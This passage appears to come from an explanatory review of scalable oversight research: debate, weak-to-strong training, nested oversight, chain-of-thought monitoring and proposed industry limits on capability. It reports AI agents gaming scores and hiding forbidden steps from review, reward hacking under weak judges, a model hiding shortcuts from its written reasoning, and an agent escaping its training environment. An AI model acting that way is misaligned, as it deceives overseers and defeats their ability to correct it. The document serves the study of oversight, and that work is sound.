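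The judge rejects a true claim if the system cannot find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because their method cannot distinguish a fragile argument for a true claim from one for a false claim. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's present authors found and fixed the error.

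### Reviewers who looked in the wrong place

Most people who review an AI system's work have no opposing system to point out flaws, so they have to guess where a flaw might be. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the automatic tests fail. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the tests but violated one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

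Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.30 in the first round when they had and 4.12 when they had not. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. A manager who asked these reviewers how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about whether the code worked.

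In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, so laziness was not the main problem. The table shows how many got through each stage of finding and fixing a defect.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

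(Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages.)

The largest share of missed flaws came from checks that didn't target a particular flaw, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would have exposed the error, because the total would have been 50 instead of zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have. In five cases, participants saw output that revealed the flaw but misread it.

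Participants who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects before they saw their results from the first three tasks and 51 percent afterwards. An obvious failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure is only suggestive because it comes from six people.

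Participants had little reason to be thorough, since nothing bad would happen if the code failed, and one of them said so. Professional reviewers might do better. But each task was a single short function that an advanced programmer could have written without help, so the silent defects were hard to catch even without a large capability gap. A more capable system could produce work in which it is much less obvious what to test.

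### When the experts disagree

A code reviewer can at least run the code, but someone choosing between two research proposals cannot find out which is better until somebody has done the research, and sometimes not even then. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make this choice for AI safety research. They had a model write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

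Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher had confidently scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of those choices.

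The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would, 19 times out of 20, score between about 40 and 60 percent, so even this result is hard to distinguish from luck. The other models did no better than chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Some of the other models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

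One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A more basic problem is that the score measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A model with worse judgement than the researchers would score badly, but so might one with much better judgement. An overseer who supervised a superhuman researcher by comparing its preferences with her own could not tell whether its judgement was better or worse than hers.

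Results from other tests of research judgement vary with what is measured. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They also cite broader analyses, according to which AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds a human expert baseline.

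*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that judging proposals by how good they look can mislead a reviewer. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with papers that human researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer short of time is likely to notice the presentation first.

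### When a measurement can settle it

AI systems have done much better at safety research when researchers could measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

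Each score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so raising a model from 60 to 80 percent on a test scored 50 percent. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so that an agent could not do well by improving on only one of them. A method that achieved 81 percent of the possible improvement on one test and 1 percent on another would score 9 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 41 percent. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general tasks. On a further test that they kept hidden from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

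For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average. Starting them from a human idea did not improve their results.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and his co-authors acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of about 150, so part of its score was luck. If 150 methods were equally good, random error alone would put the best one more than two and a half standard deviations above their average. The comparison shows what agents can achieve with fast, reliable feedback, but it is weaker evidence about who has the better ideas.

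The agents also tried to cheat. Other AI systems monitored 1,601 runs and detected cheating in 2.4 percent, which the researchers excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the tests or hid a forbidden step from the automatic review. The true rate could be higher, because the monitors may have missed some cheating. Without the hidden test and the code review, some of this cheating would have looked like progress.

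### Which work stays checkable as the gap grows

A wider capability gap affects some kinds of checking much more than others, and it matters least for work with a formal specification. The proof checker Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so a more capable author has no better chance of getting flawed work accepted unless people have misread the statement or left something out of the specification.

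An overseer can also judge work it could not have done if the result is measurable, but it has to keep improving the measurements. A more capable system will find more ways to raise its score without doing the work, as a few of Chen's agents did, so the overseer needs tests that the system cannot see or influence. Such tests are practical when each takes half an hour, but much less useful when the result takes ten years to appear, as with a company's long-range strategy.

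If a claim can be split into small parts, the judge's task can stay the same size as the debaters become more capable. But the judge then depends on an opposing system about as capable as the one under review, and the argument has to hold up under small doubts about its parts.

Many projects involve some work that people can check and some that they can't. Suppose an AI system designs a bridge for a town. Software can check the load calculations, engineers can test samples of the steel, and a second AI system can challenge each assumption in the traffic forecast. But there is no specification or agreed measure for deciding whether the town should spend the money on a bridge or a hospital, and well-informed people may disagree about that as much as the safety researchers did about proposals. A much more capable system might have a better answer, but the town would have no reliable way to confirm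 it before building.

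## How supervision has fared as the gap grows

An overseer's success depends on its own skill at finding flaws and on the supervised system's skill at getting flawed work accepted. General ability probably helps with both, but perhaps not equally. Supervision could work across a wide capability gap if ability helps overseers more, but could fail even across a narrow one if it helps the supervised systems more.

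In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play supervision games, with one model as the overseer and another as its opponent, and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

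### From general ability to skill at supervision

Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a task passes through three phases as general ability rises. At first skill doesn't change, just as a toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still can't play chess. Above some minimum ability, skill rises linearly until it reaches the highest level the task allows, where it stays flat.

| General rating *g* | Task rating |
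|---|---|
| Up to *g*₁ | *E*₁ |
| Between *g*₁ and *g*₂ | *E*₁ + *m*(*g* − *g*₁) |
| *g*₂ and above | *E*₁ + *m*(*g*₂ − *g*₁) |

Each game has one such curve for overseers and another for their opponents. The slope *m* is the number of points of task skill a model gains for each additional point of general rating. The starting level *E*₁ is the model's task skill before general ability begins to help, so a higher *E*₁ for overseers than for opponents means that the game favours overseers from the outset.

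Suppose an overseer and its opponent have the same general rating, but the overseer starts 100 points ahead at the task and therefore wins 64 percent of their games. The overseer's slope is 1 and the opponent's is 0.5, so if both general ratings rise by 200 points, the overseer gains 200 points at the task and the opponent gains 100. The overseer is then 200 points ahead and wins 76 percent. If the slopes were swapped, its lead would disappear.

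To test whether the three phases occur, Engels and colleagues had models write programs that play a counting game. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of five tokens after every turn. As expected, the ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose in the middle of the range, and were flat again among models that had found the strategy. A few of the weaker models did not fit this pattern.

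### Better judges and unchanged debaters

In the debate game, the judge read three rounds of argument before choosing between the debaters' answers. Engels and colleagues drew 20 questions from each of four standard collections. Their main results come from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

Judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters hardly changed. One would expect this if both debaters are equally able, because a more capable model argues better for both the true answer and the false one. The pattern was similar in two of the other datasets. In the last, BoolQ, neither judges nor debaters changed much.

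If the debaters' line is flat, a judge's accuracy depends on the judge's own ability and hardly at all on the size of the gap. That would be good news for supervision, but the accuracy was poor. Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often supervision would succeed across a gap of 400 general points with the best number of intermediate overseers. The estimate for debate was 51.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The estimates for the three other games, where a guessing overseer would almost never win, ranged from 9.4 to 13.5 percent.

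### A chain of overseers

People might be able to supervise a far more capable system indirectly. They could check a system slightly more capable than themselves, use it to check the next, and so on up to the one they are worried about. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every check has to succeed, because a system that wrongly passes becomes the next overseer.

Let *G* be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system. Let *D* be the task deficit, which is how far the first overseer's skill at the task falls short of the final system's. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has *n* equal steps, its chance of success is

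p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

If the general gap is 400 points and the task deficit is 100, the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability but only 100 points ahead at the task. With slopes of 1, an opponent with the same general ability as the first overseer would be 400 points worse at the task than the final system, and so 300 points worse than the overseer. The game favours overseers, but the final system is capable enough to overcome this. In the last column of the table, the task deficit equals the general gap of 400, so the game favours neither side.

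| Steps | Success of each step | Success of the chain | Chain with a deficit of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% |

Going from one step to two raises each check's chance of success from 36 to 64 percent, so both checks succeed about 41 percent of the time, which is better than a single step. A third step makes each check only slightly easier but adds another chance to fail. However small the steps become, no check can be easier than one against an opponent of equal general ability, which succeeds only 85 percent of the time here. Ten checks at nearly that rate will usually include a failure, so the best number of steps is finite.

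Engels and colleagues show that when the game strongly favours overseers and failures are rare, the best number of steps approaches *G* × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. When the task deficit is at least as large as the general gap, a single step is best. The overseer then has no advantage even over an opponent of equal ability, so each step in the chain succeeds at most half the time.

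A chain also needs its later overseers to be better at the task than the first. If overseers gain only half a point of task skill for each point of general capability, the second overseer improves less on the first. In the example with a deficit of 100, two steps then succeed 32 percent of the time, which is worse than one step. If overseers gain one and a half points instead, two steps succeed 49 percent of the time. Once the first overseer has reached the task ceiling, replacing it with a more capable one does not help.

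Chains cope badly with a growing gap. If the game stays the same and the final system becomes another 400 points more capable, the task deficit rises to 500. One step then succeeds only 5 percent of the time, and the best chain, which has four steps, 17 percent. That is 41 percent of 41 percent, and each further 400 points costs about the same factor again. A blog post by the same team, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success in their games falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. (Debate is an exception, since guessing prevents it from falling much below half.)

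Even a reliable check is likely to fail eventually if people repeat it enough times. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which a single failure means permanent loss of control. If a check succeeds 99 percent of the time and takes place every month, the chance of no failures falls to one half after 69 months, or just under six years.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, so an overseer can also be a teacher. These judgements will contain more mistakes as the answers become harder to assess. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what a strong model learns from a teacher that is often wrong.

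Working at OpenAI, they used a small language model in place of the human teacher. They first trained it on correct answers and then had it answer new questions, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those answers. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. They measured success by the

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

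If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 percent, and the large model trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. For example, a teacher that sorts customer reviews into pleased and displeased might take sarcasm literally. A student that understands sarcasm may infer the intended distinction and sort the sarcastic reviews correctly, or it may learn to misclassify them as the teacher does. Burns and colleagues saw signs of both. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student picked up the teacher's errors.

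On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80 percent by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. But students recovered only about 10 percent of the gap on the task closest to how developers train chatbots, which was to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

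The effect of a wider gap in size between teacher and student depended on the task. On the language tasks, larger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap. On chess puzzles they recovered a smaller share, which could exceed 40 percent when the teacher was close to the student in size but was almost zero for the smallest teachers. Training through a chain of two intermediate models helped with chess, but it helped little on the language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because adding intermediate models helps only if students learn better from teachers closer to their own size.

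They also give two reasons why people may have a harder time teaching a superhuman model than GPT-2 had teaching GPT-4. First, a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could easily learn to copy their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little practice at imitating GPT-2. Second, GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing that contained the right answers, but nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to read.

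Later work has improved on these results. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method for learning when to trust a weak teacher's answers and training a student only on the trusted ones. It reports that these students matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on correct answers in general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Training a chain of successively stronger students worked better than training the strongest student directly from the weak teacher.

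*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student model that is right 60 percent of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70 percent of the time and reach 75 percent. It considers complementary knowledge as a possible explanation, meaning that the two models are right about different questions. If so, a student would learn little from a teacher that gets the same questions wrong, however accurate the teacher is. This could become a problem if developers train successive models on similar data.

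In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the problem by proposing and testing their own training methods. According to Anthropic, two human researchers had first spent seven days on it with a pair of small models and recovered 23 percent of the gap. After five more days and about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97 percent. But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

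Another Anthropic experiment, with a large commercial model, went better. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap in safety scores. The finished Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's usual training, closed 72 percent. The weaker model did improve the stronger one, but it used test scores to see which solutions worked. A human overseer without a good test would have to judge Opus's behaviour unaided.

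### Debates before weaker judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and software marked genuine quotations. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions.

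| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that seemed most convincing. The judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. In debate, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the true answer more than the other side, perhaps because the side with the true answer could find better quotations.

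These judges lacked information, not ability. A model judge that could read the story was right 92 percent of the time. Much of the benefit of debate therefore came from passing on evidence. A superhuman system might have the same information as its overseer but understand it better.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, including problems in mathematics, logic and science. They used nine tasks in all, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than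 alone. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate.

Debate had a clearer advantage when the stronger system chose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A consultant arguing alone convinced the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, the judge caught wrong answers far more often but also rejected more right ones. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for training, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

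Newer models have made it easier to see when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The table compares the judge's gain from adding a critic with the models' success at solving such problems alone. The gain is in percentage points on a score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

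| Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |

The last two pairs have almost the same gap, but debate helped one and not the other. Debate helped even at the widest gap. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Where debate failed, critics were no better than judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and judges did less checking after seeing the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test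 for both conditions before relying on a judge.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. A weak judge may do better when the models collaborate than when they argue. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 percent on average but slightly lowered that of two stronger judges.

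Human judges may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, people chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A consultant arguing for one side made no significant difference.

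Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. Both started far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

People did improve, but they started below 50 percent, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a misleading belief about the topic. Judging by the percentages, only about 90 people took part in the main experiment, so their final accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Discussion among similar judges was less helpful. Outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, so discussion could lead a panel of near-identical overseers away from the correct answer.

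### Training under a weak judge

In all of these debate experiments, the debaters had already finished training. A system that learns from a judge's verdicts has thousands of chances to discover what the judge gets wrong. It can then earn higher rewards while its work gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not change during training. In one version, it saw only the model's solution. In the other, it also saw a critique by the same model in a second role, in which the model was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution.

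Without a critic, the rewards kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the difference between that result and training without a critic. Staying near the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, a developer could not tell when to stop training.

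The researchers then widened the gap by preventing the judge from reasoning at length. Reward hacking began sooner, but letting the model reply to the critic recovered most of the loss. Extra rounds had no effect in Elasky's experiments, so they may matter only when the judge is very weak or the debaters are still learning.

The method also needed a limit on critique length. In early trials, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, which fixed the problem but would also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. A more capable critic may find a weakness that a word limit does not address.

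### How far the estimates can be trusted

Engels's estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The study used 14 models, all available by early 2025, the most capable being a version of GPT-4o. Their general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue in the same direction beyond that range. If one side reaches a task ceiling just outside it, the real figure could be much higher or much lower.

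General ratings from Chatbot Arena also depend on what people like. A friendly or well-formatted answer can win votes without being more correct, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the departures from their curves. Elasky's results suggest a more basic problem with using a single score for general ability. If the success of debate depends on how well the critic and judge recognise errors, even an accurate score will miss what matters most. Human overseers also have no Arena rating, so the framework can't yet be used to measure how far above a person any system is.

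The chain formula multiplies the chances of success at each step, which is right only if the steps are independent. In the two-step example, each check succeeds 64 percent of the time, so the formula gives 41 percent for the chain. The true figure could be as high as 64 percent if the checks always succeed together, or as low as 28 percent if they never fail together. Models from one developer may well share weaknesses, but no one has measured a full chain of this kind. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest.

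They also told the opposing models to work against their overseers. A system without that aim would be easier to supervise than estimated, while one that had learned in training to mislead its overseer might be harder because it would have had practice. Prompting cannot show which case future systems will resemble more. Kenton and Janzer's team found that models prompted to give wrong answers soon abandoned the instruction when training rewarded convincing the judge, so prompting a model to play a role may be a poor way to imitate a system with a lasting goal.

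None of these experiments used a system far beyond human ability at the task. Mathematicians' recent difficulties with AI proofs show that such systems now exist in some fields, but researchers can't score an overseer without knowing the right answers, which are hardest to know where the system is furthest ahead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method of this kind in production.

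## Narrowing or limiting the gap

People can respond to a growing capability gap by giving overseers more resources or by limiting the systems they oversee. AI companies have mostly done the first. In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also began to propose limits, partly because one of their best tools for monitoring AI systems was becoming less reliable.

### AI reviewers and written reasoning

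AI agents produce far more work than people can read, so developers have other AI models review it and pass anything suspicious to a person. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody could watch human employees continuously, and that most people would object if a company tried. AI agents leave extensive logs that another system can check around the clock.

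False alarms limit how much this helps. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewing model that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will send people 90 real problems and about 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 105 people working full time. The company could make the reviewer less sensitive, so that it flags only one harmless action in 10,000 but catches 60 percent of the harmful ones. Two people could then check the flags, but the reviewer would miss 40 harmful actions a day.

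A reviewer can do better if it sees why an agent acted as it did. Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read another's chain of thought during programming tasks and look for signs of reward hacking. This could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. A reader can recognise a plan to fake a program's test results even if it couldn't have written the program, and GPT-4o could monitor the more capable o3-mini.

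Monitoring a model's written reasoning works partly because of how the model is designed. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does in long division. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) adds that models have trouble leaving information out of their reasoning even when told to. It also describes it as lucky that models reason in ordinary language at all.

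*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, recommends more work on monitoring models' reasoning but warns that this misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI made such monitoring its main way of checking whether its models behave as intended. Its rule is to reward a model for its results and neither reward nor penalise its reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. A developer whose customers can read a model's reasoning will be tempted to train away anything embarrassing, and OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers.

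### Why OpenAI relies on it less

In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's tests show it can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. He gives three causes, each of which worsens as models become more useful or more capable.

Models now write to people and other AI systems and use tools while they reason, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. This makes it harder to separate the text that the company trains from the text that it leaves alone. A model that has learned to write reassuring messages to customers might carry the habit into its reasoning.

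Pachocki also says models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. A developer may not notice this. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this skill did not exist yet.

His remaining reason is that better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning. Suppose a task takes 1,000 successive steps, and a model can do 100 of them before it has to write something down. It must write down at least nine intermediate results, which an overseer can read. A model that can do 500 steps at a time needs to write down only one. Overseers therefore have less of this evidence as the gap widens, even though they need it more.

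Pachocki hopes OpenAI can make reasoning easier to monitor by learning how different training objectives interact, and he wants to train monitors that can also examine the numbers inside a network. But he expects limited confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

### Google's training accident

An obvious remedy is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. Google did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes.

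Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The table combines these figures, starting from 100 shortcuts and assuming that the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent.

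| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

There was no sign that the model took fewer shortcuts, and the number of hidden shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating slightly less, and one who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

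The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger runs. The cause is fairly clear, though, because in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Competitors may find it hard to do the same, because the penalty makes one measure of safety look much better.

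### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues, writing about the use of AI to do AI research, define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. They count a person as overseeing research only if the person understands it and uses that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors. The oversight gap is separate from the capability gap, and it can widen even while a company improves its monitoring, if the need for oversight grows faster.

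Suppose researchers produce 400 changes a day to an AI system's code, and reviewers can examine 200 of them properly. The company then buys AI tools that double what the reviewers can examine and quadruple what the researchers produce. Reviewers can now examine 400 changes out of 1,600, so the share they can examine has fallen from half to a quarter.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight people carry out. A company with excellent monitoring tools may not use them, whether to save money or to meet a deadline. Automation can give researchers more time for review, but they may use it to make models more capable instead. If they stop writing code themselves, they may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. However, more capable systems may make fewer errors and so need less checking.

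To find out which effects are stronger, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record how researchers spend their time, what their AI systems have permission to do, and how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions. This information is fairly easy to collect. Recording AI systems' attempts to subvert oversight takes more effort, and studying in retrospect how well oversight worked takes the most. Such studies are probably the most informative, because the hours spent on review don't reliably indicate how many errors were found. The programmers who missed silent defects in AI-written code were nearly as confident as those who fixed them.

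Companies can also plant known problems and count how many their reviewers catch. This directly measures how well oversight works, but showing that reviewers are very reliable takes many tests. If they catch all 100 planted problems, their true miss rate could still be as high as 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The result also applies only to problems like the planted ones, and a system much more capable than the testers might cause a kind of problem they had not thought of.

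### Proposals to limit AI systems

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed the second response, which is to hold back the systems themselves. Developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss (or, equivalently, perplexity) and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be (*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

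On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed broader limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't say who would check that developers complied or what would happen if one didn't. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it, and that this had "a real competitive cost".

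*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for limiting even well-behaved systems: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This reasoning is too strong for work with a formal specification, since people can safely use a machine-checked proof that none of them understands. It is more convincing for a decision such as where to build a hospital, because nobody can write a complete test of the right answer.

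On the same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a speed limit. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the speed limit as one of five principles Amodei wants in legislation. Others include outside auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

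### Objections to a cap on loss

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks.

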